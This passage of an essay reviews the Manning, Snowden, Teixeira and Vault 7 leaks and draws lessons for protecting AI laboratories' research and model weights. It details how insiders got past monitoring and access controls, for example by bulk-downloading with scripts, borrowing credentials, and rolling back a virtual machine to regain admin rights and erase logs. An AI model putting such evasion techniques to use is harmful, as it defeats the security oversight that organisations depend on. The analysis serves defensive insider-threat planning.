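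Her superiors also had warnings about her. In *Investigations* (2012), O'Brien collected press accounts of an Army inquiry led by Lieutenant General Robert Caslen. Unnamed officials said Manning had thrown chairs and shouted at higher-ranking soldiers, and that her direct supervisor had advised against sending her to Iraq. A mental health specialist reportedly gave the same advice. The unit was short of analysts and took her anyway, and each of her commanders assumed someone else was dealing with the problem. The Army disciplined 15 people. Caslen sent one officer a letter for failing to make sure the SCIF was properly certified.

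### Why the compartmented material stayed safe

Everything Manning is known to have given WikiLeaks was classified Secret or lower, although she had a higher clearance. The Guardian, one of the newspapers that received the cables, counted only about 15,600 marked Secret. More than half of the cables were unclassified.

Compartments partly explain this. Agencies are not allowed to put SCI on SIPRNet, so the databases that Manning searched there did not contain any. SCI has a separate network, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, or JWICS. But Wired reported in June 2010 that Manning had told Lamo she had two secured laptops, one for each network. She would not have had access to every compartment, but she could probably get to some compartmented intelligence.

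Her own choices may explain why she left it alone. She searched for material that WikiLeaks had asked for or that she thought the public should see. She told WikiLeaks that the war reports had "already been sanitized of any source identifying information", which suggests that she did not set out to expose sources. She may also have expected closer monitoring on JWICS, since intelligence agencies had better detection tools than the rest of the military. The public record does not show which reason mattered most. A spy with the same access might have started with the other laptop, so the case is weak evidence that compartments stop someone who is already inside one.

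The State Department's other cables are a better test. Kennedy testified that the department put about 250,000 cables on the shared database and sent 2.4 million through other systems. Those systems deliver cables to agencies according to what each has said it needs, and State also uses captions to limit who receives sensitive ones. Some cables probably went both ways, so we cannot say exactly how many this protected. Most of them were not in compartments, but they were safer because a single account in Iraq could not search and copy them all. AI companies could get much of this benefit by splitting up their largest collections of research, without any read-ins.

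### Disputed damage

In their 2011 testimony, Takai and Ferguson said the leak had harmed national security and endangered people who had tried to cooperate with the United States. Robert Gates, then the secretary of defense, called the releases embarrassing and awkward but thought the consequences for foreign policy were "fairly modest".

Manning's trial produced more specific evidence, much of which her lawyers summarized in their appeal, the *Manning Filed Brief*. Brigadier General Robert Carr, who had led a Pentagon task force that reviewed the leaked documents, testified that he did not know of anyone killed because of the war reports. He mentioned a killing by the Taliban but could not connect it to the leak, and the judge disregarded that testimony. An expert on al Qaeda knew of only two occasions when the group had used the material, in a magazine and a propaganda video. Kennedy said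 that foreigners had become less frank with American diplomats and that some embassies had begun to put less in their cables. When the judge asked how often he had heard about this, he said that a "relatively small number of people" had reported it.

Manning's lawyers chose testimony that helped her, and the judge heard some of the evidence in closed session. But the government's own 2011 review reached a broadly similar conclusion, finding that the leak had little effect on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to The Washington Times (2017), which reported on a heavily redacted version. One of the review's firmest conclusions, stated with "high confidence", was only that the Iraq reports would not personally affect American leaders there. That conclusion did not cover Iraqi villagers. BuzzFeed News, which had obtained the review, reported that the review also warned of possible serious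 damage to informants and other people in Afghanistan.

The evidence fits Gates's view better than it fits the most dire warnings. Still, nobody could check how the Taliban chose its victims, and Kennedy was right that you cannot know what someone is not telling you. The leak exposed some people to a risk they had not agreed to, even if the worst predictions did not come true.

In 2013 Judge Denise Lind acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge. Lind convicted her of most of the others, including six counts under the Espionage Act, and sentenced her to 35 years. Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and Manning left prison that May.

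### The public-interest defense

Manning told Lamo that she could have sold the files to Russia or China but believed they belonged "in the public domain". Her lawyers said she wanted people to know the human cost of the two wars and how much the government was hiding to avoid embarrassment.

The helicopter video is probably the strongest example in her favor. It shows American crews firing on a group of men in Baghdad in 2007, in an attack that killed two Reuters employees. Reuters had tried and failed to get the video through a freedom of information request. Supporters also credit the cables with revealing American drone strikes in Yemen and spying on the United Nations, and Amnesty International claimed that they had helped fuel the Arab Spring, according to Courthouse News' *'Open Diplomacy' or Espionage?* Retired diplomats disagreed about whether that kind of openness did more good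 than harm.

None of this gave Manning a legal defense. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and the appeals court rejected her claim that the First Amendment protected her.

The defense is morally much stronger for the video than for the cables. Manning could watch the video and decide that people ought to see it, but she could not have read 250,000 cables in a few weeks, let alone weighed each one's public value against its risks. At sentencing, she said she should have "worked more aggressively inside the system".

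A limit on bulk downloads would have stopped Manning from taking most of the cables, but not from taking the video. In an AI company, such a limit would still let an employee expose a particular wrong with a few documents. It would help protect model weights but would do almost nothing to protect an algorithmic insight that fits on one page.

### Executive Order 13587

The State Department cut its cable database off from SIPRNet in November 2010 but kept it on JWICS. It also considered letting people search the cables without showing them the full text, as Kennedy (2011) explained in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*. A search would show details such as the subject line, and the reader would then request the cable through their own agency. This is close to what Directive 501 called for in 2009. It would have let an analyst discover that a cable existed without letting a program like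 Wget collect the whole archive.

Some officials feared that the government would go back to hoarding information. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the hearing, warned against "putting an axe to a problem that requires a scalpel". President Obama tried to avoid a return to hoarding in *Executive Order 13587*, which he signed on October 7, 2011. It first says that authorized users around the world need classified information immediately, then calls for better ways to share it securely.

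Obama required every agency with classified networks to put a senior official in charge of sharing and protecting information, set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance, according to DVIDS's *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*. Because agencies might rate their own compliance too highly, he also had the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency jointly set technical standards and check whether agencies met them, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *White House issues order to plug future WikiLeaks*. A steering committee coordinated the work, and a task force under the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence designed a government-wide insider-threat program.

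In November 2012 the White House issued minimum standards for these programs. Agencies had to monitor activity on classified networks, train employees to report worrying behavior, and combine information from their security, personnel and counterintelligence offices. The last requirement fits the Manning case particularly well, because her supervisors knew about her outbursts and the State Department's servers had a record of her downloads, but nobody was in a position to see both.

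This kind of monitoring can also discourage people from reporting misconduct. Obama's order forbids using the programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Employees may still hesitate if they know software is recording their searches, especially if they are unsure which disclosures the law covers. An AI company that copies these programs should let its staff raise concerns through a channel that the security team does not control.

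Some of the new controls were in place by early 2012. The military was monitoring SIPRNet for unusual behavior and had its first formal program to check compliance with access rules, according to Pentagon officials quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2012). Unusual behavior is harder to detect when the user is a system administrator, who may move thousands of files on a normal day. After Airman Jack Teixeira leaked secrets online, the Air Force again had to improve how it determined whether cleared people had a need to know particular information, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*.

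## Edward Snowden, Jack Teixeira and the access of system administrators

The monitoring that agencies adopted after Manning's leak works badly on system administrators, who routinely copy, move and delete other people's files. Edward Snowden was an administrator for the NSA when he began collecting the documents he gave to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit, and in 2022 and 2023 he shared secrets with a group of online friends. Both had passed the vetting for SCI and read a great deal of material unrelated to maintaining computers.

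### What an administrator can reach

A custodian controls access to a paper compartment by checking names against a list. On a computer, the list is a setting that somebody has to be able to change. Administrators can usually reset a password, add an account to the list, or restore files from a backup. On many systems they can open any file directly, because the software does not apply its normal permissions to their accounts. They need these powers when a disk fails or when the only person with access to a folder leaves. So a compartment with thirty names on its list may also be open to five people in the computer department who were never read in.

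An organization can restrict system administrators' access by encrypting files and giving the keys only to the compartment's members. Administrators can then back up the files without reading them, but they can't repair a damaged document or make the text searchable, and members who lose the keys also lose the files. The organization can also adopt a two-person rule, which requires a second administrator to approve a sensitive action or be in the room when it is carried out. An insider then needs an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them, which is a real risk when administrators are busy. The rule also takes up the second administrator's time.

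Both methods are harder to apply in AI research. A computer normally has to decrypt model weights to run them, and the engineers who fix a failed training run may need to see the weights and the code.

### Snowden in Hawaii

The most detailed public account of what Snowden did is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). The committee was hostile to him. To avoid interfering with a possible trial, it did not interview him or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read interviews that others conducted with the co-workers. The review's account of the technical steps comes largely from the NSA's forensic work, so it is probably more reliable than the account of his character.

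Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012 as a contractor for Dell. He worked at an underground site at Kunia, where he moved large numbers of files between servers that NSA staff used to share documents. Lonny Anderson, then the NSA's chief technology officer, told NPR in September 2013 that an administrator in Snowden's job was supposed to move especially sensitive documents somewhere safer.

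Snowden began copying in bulk on July 12, 2012. He used Wget, the program that Manning had used, and a similar one called DownThemAll, both of which the NSA provided for administrators. For internal sites with numbered pages, he wrote a short script to fetch the pages in order. He then used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' personal network drives. He still could not access some material, so he asked several co-workers for their login credentials, according to the House Intelligence Committee. One of them later lost a security clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his colleagues.

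Snowden's copying set off no alert because his job involved moving a lot of data. When another administrator asked why his personal drive was unusually full, Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. Obama's order on insider threats was already nine months old, but Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not installed its newest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site because the network there lacked the capacity.

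Snowden still had to get the files out of the building. The NSA recorded what people did on ordinary workstations. In August 2012 he asked for a different setup, a desktop computer that he used only to display a virtual computer running on a server. Many desks in Hawaii had this setup, which left a gap in the controls. Most details of the gap are still secret.

In March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, a job that gave him access to more documents. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he had taken it to get access to lists of computers the NSA had broken into. His new desk did not have the workstation he needed, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old building after hours to remove files. He had no other reason to go there, so comparing building entries with current assignments might have exposed him, but apparently nobody did this. He flew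 to Hong Kong in May, and *The Guardian* published the first article on June 5.

The NSA had also missed warnings about Snowden when he first became a contractor. He had left the CIA in 2009 after repeated disputes with his supervisors. The NSA checked Scattered Castles, the shared access database, before a new entry appeared in his record. In 2010 the CIA refused him access because of what the database then showed, but he kept his clearance. The contractor that reinvestigated him in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors, and the only character references it found were his mother and girlfriend.

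The House Intelligence Committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. It named automatic detection of programs like Wget, a two-person rule for transfers to removable media, and disabling drives on the computers of people who did not need them. This seems right, since the Pentagon had already disabled most of the drives on its Secret network after Manning, and the NSA had far more sensitive material to lose.

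### Accessed, taken and published

The House Intelligence Committee says Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, the network for compartmented intelligence. The committee's press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), calls the figure an estimate.

Barton Gellman, a journalist who received an archive from Snowden, disputes the official count. Gellman (2016) points out that senior intelligence officials had repeatedly said they could only guess how much Snowden took. Michael Flynn, who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director in 2013, said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that the official count was much too high, and that he had left traces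 so investigators could distinguish the files he had copied from those he had only opened.

A script that fetches a page also copies it, so the difference between opening and copying may be small for much of the material. But Snowden first saved files to a drive inside the NSA's network and may not have carried all of them out, so the 1.5 million is best understood as an upper estimate. He gave fewer documents to journalists. At the end of October 2013, Alexander put that number between 50,000 and 200,000. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 documents, less than a tenth of one percent of the 1.5 million.

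The committee's main charge against Snowden is that most of what he took concerned military and intelligence work rather than anyone's privacy. This would be unsurprising if a script had collected the files indiscriminately, but the objection is still serious. Snowden told *The Guardian* that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed, but it is hard to see how he could have done that for even 50,000 documents while working full-time.

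Nobody outside the government can say how much harm Snowden did. The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution and found 13 high-risk issues, according to the committee's *Snowden report highlights*. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset of the documents. The committee also wrote that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence since he reached Moscow, but the government redacted the committee's evidence. Snowden denied the contact. He said a Russian official who seemed to confirm it had only been speculating, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016).

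Gellman's reporting depended on Snowden's leak, and he was writing a book about it, but he had examined the records behind some of the committee's claims. The committee's summary states that Snowden never earned the equivalent of a high school degree. Gellman, however, had seen a state report that Snowden had passed the equivalency test in 2004. In a footnote to its full report, the committee mentioned such records but still doubted them, because Snowden had written online in 2006 that he had no diploma.

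### Which compartments held

The SI control system, which covers intercepted communications, did very little to stop Snowden. The secret court order in *The Guardian*'s first article was marked SI, as were the slides on PRISM, a program for obtaining data from American internet companies. Because the NSA's main work is intercepting communications, it has to give most of its staff access to SI. It relied on need-to-know to limit what people with that access could see, but its shared servers did not enforce this limit against an administrator.

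The NSA also had narrower compartments for what it calls exceptionally controlled information. Snowden describes getting past one of them in his memoir *Permanent Record* (2019). He had looked for an inspector general's report on Stellar Wind, the surveillance program that President Bush began after September 11, but had found only a public version. Later, somebody left a draft of the secret report on a system where it did not belong. An automatic search for forbidden code words flagged the file and alerted Snowden, the administrator, so that he could remove it. This is his own account, but *The Guardian* did publish such a draft in June 2013. If it is accurate, Snowden was able to read the report because of a search meant to protect it, even though he was not on the compartment's access list.

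Another of these compartments seems to have worked better. The documents about telephone companies that helped the NSA mostly used code names, such as Fairview, instead of real ones. *The New York Times* and ProPublica did not publicly identify Fairview as AT&T until August 2015. One clue was that Fairview's damaged undersea cable had returned to service on the same date as one AT&T operated. The compartment had kept AT&T's name out of the files, but less protected documents contained enough detail to identify the company. AI companies that give a secret training method a code name have the same problem if schedules and computing budgets outside the compartment describe what the method does.

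Snowden also had to borrow credentials and change jobs to get some of what he wanted, so the NSA's access limits did slow him down. The public record cannot show how many compartments he failed to enter. Journalists have published only a small part of what he gave them, and they held some documents back at the government's request.

### The phone-records ruling

The court order in the first article concerned a program that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let it demand records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. A secret court had approved the program many times since 2006, after hearing only from the government's lawyers.

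In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records went beyond what the law allowed. The judges called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted", since it would make almost everyone's calls relevant to some future investigation. They did not decide whether the program was constitutional. In June Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies.

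The case would probably never have reached that court without Snowden. In February 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could sue over phone records because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order named Verizon. Until the leak, the government had kept the program secret from the people with the best reason to test whether it was legal.

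But the ruling covers only one program. Congress has renewed the law behind PRISM more than once, and much of what Snowden exposed was spying on foreigners abroad, which American law generally allows. The ruling strongly supports his decision to reveal the phone-records order but does not justify taking the other documents.

### Whether internal channels could have worked

The House Intelligence Committee argues that Snowden had lawful alternatives. He could have complained to the inspectors general of the NSA, the Pentagon or the intelligence community, or to the intelligence committees in Congress. He told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence that he had. He did raise two matters within the NSA, though neither was a report of wrongdoing. In June 2012 he visited a compliance office to complain that a training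 test on surveillance rules was rigged, and in April 2013 he emailed the agency's lawyers to ask whether executive orders rank equally with statutes.

Snowden may have raised his concerns in conversations that nobody wrote down. The committee wrote that none of his co-workers or supervisors remembered him questioning the legality or morality of American intelligence work. Yet its report mentions a colleague from an earlier posting who recalled him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, though such a remark falls far short of a formal complaint.

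The two sides also disagree about whether the law would have protected him. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 let contractors take urgent concerns to Congress. The House Intelligence Committee admits that the act did not explicitly prohibit reprisals, but relies on a Pentagon regulation that told senior leaders to prevent reprisals. According to Gellman, *The Washington Post* examined the claim that Snowden could have relied on whistleblower protections and found it largely incorrect. Congress explicitly prohibited reprisals against intelligence contractors in January 2018, which suggests that the earlier protection was at best unclear.

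Even with full whistleblower protection, Snowden's complaint might have achieved nothing. The president's lawyers and the secret court had approved the phone-records program, and the intelligence committees already knew about it. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall objected to it but could only hint at their reasons in public. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then added "not wittingly". George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that his office could have explained to Snowden what he had misunderstood.

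Internal channels can deal with an official who breaks rules that superiors want to enforce. They are much weaker when the superiors have approved the conduct and the dispute is over what the law means. An AI company's staff could face this problem if they thought a secret project was dangerous and the chief executive had already approved it. They would need to be able to complain to someone who had no part in that decision and had the authority to change it.

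Snowden could still have taken the phone-records order to Wyden, who had access to the program and wanted a debate about it. He says Clapper's testimony was his breaking point, but by then he had been copying files for eight months.

### The NSA's forty fixes

In August 2013 Alexander announced that the NSA would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent and automate much of their work. The agency also drew up Secure the Net, a set of 40 measures that tightened controls on computers and data and increased oversight of staff. Anderson told NPR that the agency was tagging sensitive documents so that only people who needed to see them could open them. The House Intelligence Committee directed the NSA to adopt a two-person rule for administrators in Tier 3, one of three levels of privileged access, and for some in Tier 2.

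The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) describes the progress of seven of the 40 measures three years after the leak. According to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a heavily redacted version became public that year.

The NSA had completed two of the seven measures. It had sorted administrators into tiers with different powers, and it had counted its administrators and removed privileges from some who did not need them. It had partly completed two more. It required two people for access to data centers and machine rooms, but auditors found unlocked server racks at sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. It had introduced a second login step for administrators but did not apply it to everyone in a high-risk role.

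The other three had not worked. The NSA was not monitoring all its privileged users with the technology it had planned. It also had not reduced the number of privileged users or the number of data transfer agents, who may move files on and off its systems with removable media.

The NSA failed to reduce its numbers of privileged users and data transfer agents because it had no reliable count of either before the leak. Officials told the auditors that they had tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In the summer of 2013 the agency removed some users' privileges and let them reapply by email, and the total then rose steadily. The NSA kept its list of data transfer agents manually, and the list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the agency made everyone who wanted this role apply for it. It received fewer applications than its own unsupported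 guess at the old total, so it recorded a reduction, but the number of agents then grew for the next 12 months.

The NSA replied that its progress was "a good news story" and that no plan could remove the risk entirely. It had understandably acted quickly in an emergency, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found that it had never written a proper strategy or decided how to measure success, and that it had reported some measures as complete when they were not. The auditors had picked measures they considered especially risky, so their results are weak evidence about the other 33.

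Two days before the auditors finished, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor who had worked at the NSA. He had been taking secret material home for about two decades and had continued after the new controls took effect. AI companies could at least avoid the NSA's first mistake by counting their privileged users before a leak.

### Jack Teixeira's warnings

Airman First Class Jack Teixeira joined the Air National Guard in September 2019 and passed vetting for Top Secret and SCI access in June 2021, when he was 19. He maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The job gave him an account on JWICS, where he could read intelligence reports on the war in Ukraine and many other subjects.

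The FBI believes Teixeira began posting secrets on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, as early as February 2022. At first he typed out passages, but around January 2023 he started posting photographs of documents. He had taken the documents home because he feared colleagues would catch him copying text at work. Agents arrested him that April. Unlike Snowden, he made no serious claim to be exposing wrongdoing.

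Teixeira's colleagues noticed him looking at intelligence several times. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), someone saw him reading it on classified websites in July or August 2022 and told his supervisor, who did not document it. On September 15 a colleague saw him writing on a sticky note while he read. His superiors told him to shred the note and to stop researching things he had no need to know, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he shredded it.

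On October 25, 2022, Teixeira asked such detailed questions at an intelligence briefing that leaders wondered where he had got his information and ordered him to stop his "deep dives". On January 30, 2023, a colleague caught him reading intelligence again. The squadron finally told security officials, but it played down the problem and did not give them the memos that supervisors had written about him.

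The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people in Teixeira's unit had deliberately failed to report what they knew. Some members feared that security officials might "overreact". If any of the three had come forward, the leak might have ended several months earlier. Supervisors could also avoid a slow disciplinary process by writing an informal memo, and these memos piled up without reaching anyone who could suspend his access. An AI company should make the first report easy, so that a manager can ask the security team to look at someone's access without starting a case that could end the person's career.

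### Access without need-to-know

Many people in the wing thought that a clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read anything they could find there. The Air Force Inspector General replied that technicians need access to a system to maintain it, but do not need the intelligence it contains. The wing itself had blurred this distinction by encouraging its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, a practice it called "know your why". A technician who had just heard a secret briefing could easily explain why he was reading more on the subject. A briefing at a lower classification would have served the purpose.

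As on Manning's network, no custodian judged whether a reader needed a file. The rules for SCI forbid people to acquire information that their duties do not require, but the Air Force Inspector General found that only a few security standards included this rule. Directive 501 presumes that an authorized person who asks for information needs it. That makes sense for analysts, whose work is to connect reports, but little sense for the person who repairs their computers, so an organization that adopts the presumption should tie it to people's jobs.

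At night Teixeira worked on a three-person crew that was sometimes alone in the facility, and its members could spend hours by themselves. Their main duties were to answer the phones and make sure the heating and air conditioning worked. The wing did not monitor or restrict printing, so anyone on the shift could print large numbers of documents without a supervisor noticing. Limits on what Teixeira's account could read would have helped, but a two-person rule for administrators' commands would not have, because he needed no special command to open a web page and print it.

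Teixeira's background check had turned up some negative information. It did not disqualify him, but it could have justified closer monitoring. The vetting agency did not routinely share such details with a person's unit. Withholding them protects people from prejudice over old mistakes, but it also meant that the supervisors who saw him with the sticky note did not know about the earlier concerns.

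In November 2024 a federal judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison for disclosing hundreds of pages of secrets (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*). The judge called it "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*). The Air Force had already disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander (Defense One, 2023). It also took the wing's intelligence group off its mission, which other units were still carrying out in December 2023 (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord*, 2023).

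## The CIA's Vault 7 loss: a software unit without internal compartments

Joshua Schulte took software from a CIA unit where he was one of the programmers, whereas Snowden and Teixeira mostly took material that other people had written. On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing files about the unit's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. The unit's developers shared code, changed it quickly and ran some of their own servers, so this is the closest of the government cases to an AI laboratory.

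### A hundred developers on one network

The Engineering Development Group wrote programs that collected information from the computers of foreign governments and terrorists. Jeremy Weber, one of its developers, described the work when he testified in *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2020) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. About a hundred people used the group's network, DevLAN, which held information up to Top Secret and was not connected to the internet. They worked behind a fence and armed guards, in vaults where they could not bring phones.

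The developers used ordinary commercial software on DevLAN. They kept source code in a program called Stash, where they could also discuss it, and shared notes on a wiki called Confluence. Another program compiled and tested the code after every change so they could catch mistakes early. They also talked constantly with the officers who used the tools, because each operation needed something different.

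Schulte was the main author of Brutal Kangaroo, a set of tools that used thumb drives to reach computers isolated from the internet. It replaced an earlier tool of Weber's, and Weber advised him while he wrote it. An access list limited to the people writing Brutal Kangaroo might have excluded Weber, and Schulte would then have lost the advice of the person who knew most about the problem.

A separate branch ran most of DevLAN, but the developers looked after Stash and Confluence themselves. When the developer who had brought in the software moved to another post, he passed the job to Weber, who shared it with Schulte. In January 2016 Schulte emailed colleagues about moving the servers back to the infrastructure branch, but he and Weber still ran the software that April.

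The unit had some internal limits on access. According to Weber, not everyone could open all the material that WikiLeaks later published, although Schulte could. The officers who used the tools were on another network and usually received finished tools on a CD, without access to the wiki or the stored code. But every day the system saved complete backups of the wiki and the code to a shared folder connected to the machines that ran them. An administrator could get around the limits on individual projects by copying a backup.

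### The access that managers missed

Weber considered Schulte a friend until late 2015 or early 2016, when Schulte became increasingly belligerent toward another developer. Prosecutors said in their opening statement in *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) that Schulte had falsely accused this colleague of making a death threat. In March 2016 managers moved Schulte to another branch and took him off a project. In April he used his administrator's rights to restore his control of the project, according to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Weber saw the change in the log files and immediately told management.

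The managers quickly took administrator rights over the software away from all the developers, including Schulte. On April 16 staff replaced all the digital keys on the Confluence machine with a single new one and changed its administrator password, according to the *Schulte Trial Transcript* (2020). But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers beforehand, and nobody closed it.

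That session was enough because Confluence ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state an administrator can save and later restore. Patrick Leedom, the government's forensic expert, explained the theft to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in 2022. On April 20 Schulte rolled Confluence back to a copy saved just before the password change, which gave him back his old privileges. He copied a backup from March 3, deleted log files from the server, and then returned Confluence to its state before the rollback, which erased the virtual machine's own record of the hour or so in between. Prosecutors said he had learned that day that the software would soon move to a new computer, where his remaining access would not work.

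Schulte's superiors took the warnings they received seriously, whereas Teixeira's had largely ignored theirs. They still lost the files because they removed Schulte's rights gradually while he stayed at his desk on the same network. If they had suspended his account until someone had checked every server, the CIA would have lost a few days of one programmer's work.

### How much he took

Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer, wiped its drives on May 5, and resigned from the CIA later that year. The agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks published the first files, about ten and a half months after he took them. The CIA task force admitted that if a foreign government had stolen the files and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

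The task force estimated that Schulte took at least 180 gigabytes and possibly as much as 34 terabytes of data, equivalent to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages in Microsoft Word. The range is so wide because DevLAN did not monitor what users did or keep thorough records on its servers, so investigators had to make what they called "educated assumptions" about the size and timing of the loss.

One part of the network may have stayed secure. When developers finished a tool, a separate team stored the final version and its source code in what the CIA called the Gold folder. Weber did not think he had access to it, although he was an administrator of Stash and Confluence. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder. It was better protected, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to steal. WikiLeaks had also published older code from Stash, even though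 the folder held newer versions that were easier to use.

The last reason is fairly weak, since WikiLeaks claimed to be withholding most of its archive. But if the task force was right, a modest barrier inside the same network protected the finished tools from someone who had copied the working files.

WikiLeaks made 26 disclosures between March and November 2017. Weber called the effect on the CIA's work "crippling". The developers had to stop work for a significant time, review ongoing operations and recreate many of their tools. Before the leak, a government that found one of these tools on its computers would have known that somebody was spying on it, but not necessarily who. A published user guide could connect the tool to the CIA, which would then have to stop using it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

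### Rules that the network had passed

The public learned of the CIA's findings because the task force's report became evidence at Schulte's first trial. Senator Ron Wyden got a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department and released it in 2020, as he explained in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

The CIA task force wrote that everyday security in the unit had become "woefully lax". Most of the sensitive hacking tools were not in compartments. Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The center that ran the unit had also failed to prepare for its tools becoming public.

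The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". This is probably a fair description of what managers rewarded, but the task force did not measure the value of the collaboration, and several of the faults had little to do with it. Developers can review each other's code without sharing an administrator's password or keeping every old file accessible. Compartments, however, would have restricted the collaboration itself.

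DevLAN had passed its official security review and met every CIA requirement at the time. The agency monitored its main office network well, but for years it had let individual units run their own systems outside the control of the central computer staff and largely decide how to police themselves. Regular security reviews of privileged users covered the main network but not the developers of the hacking tools. No single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure, so nobody was accountable for security failures.

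By then, Manning's and Snowden's leaks had given the government plenty of warning. The task force acknowledged that the agency had moved too slowly and cited "cultural resistance" as one reason. Sen. Ron Wyden concluded that Congress had been wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from the basic cybersecurity rules that apply to the rest of the government. The Vault 7 case supports him, since the CIA's own rules allowed a network full of hacking tools to go unmonitored.

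The task force's recommendations included "segmentation of knowledge, tools, and people" and a strict need-to-know rule for the most sensitive tools. It judged that these tools faced an exceptional threat and were exceptionally vulnerable. Obama's order sets nearly the same test for creating a special access program.

### Schulte's trials

Schulte used the CIA's poor security in his defense. Representing himself in 2022, he told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York that DevLAN's programmers called it the "Wild, Wild West". He said the network kept no record of who opened which files, that there were easier ways to reach the backups, and that investigators had picked him because he had quarreled with management. He also argued that the published files proved only that the thief had used a backup from March 3 or later.

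The task force's findings support part of what Schulte said about the network in his opening statement, which is not itself evidence, but they do not show that he was innocent. Leedom testified that investigators had examined every device on DevLAN and that the suspicious activity kept leading back to Schulte. Better records would have helped the CIA catch a thief and clear anyone it wrongly suspected.

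In March 2020 the first jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to investigators but could not agree on the main charges, CPO Magazine reported. A second jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking in July 2022. The following year Judge Jesse Furman threw out an obstruction charge but upheld most of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). In September 2023 a third jury convicted him of child pornography offenses, based on files FBI agents had found on his computer.

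Furman sentenced him to 40 years for all of these crimes on February 1, 2024. *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, published by the press freedom group RCFP, described it as the longest sentence so far for leaking defense information outside traditional spying. Schulte was still appealing in July 2025, according to Inner City Press.

While in jail awaiting trial, he also used smuggled phones to email a reporter classified information about DevLAN and the number of people in particular CIA groups.

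### The unit and an AI laboratory

An AI research group works much as Schulte's unit did. Its members build on a shared codebase, test changes quickly and learn much from work they were not assigned to. They often set up their own tools because waiting for a central office would slow them down. Managers in both places are also tempted to tolerate a difficult employee who writes good software. Weber said colleagues "took the good with the bad" when describing Schulte's rough edges.

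But the CIA's tools were easier to separate than the parts of an AI model. Brutal Kangaroo was a distinct product that other officers could use without seeing its code, so the CIA could have restricted the code to a fairly short list of people. A frontier model combines the work of many teams, and someone testing a new training technique may need to see the data, the code and the results of earlier experiments. In Schulte's unit, the closest equivalent to many algorithmic insights was Marble, a program that developers used to hide identifying text inside their tools. Everyone who used Marble needed some access to it, so a compartment around each finished tool would not have protected it.

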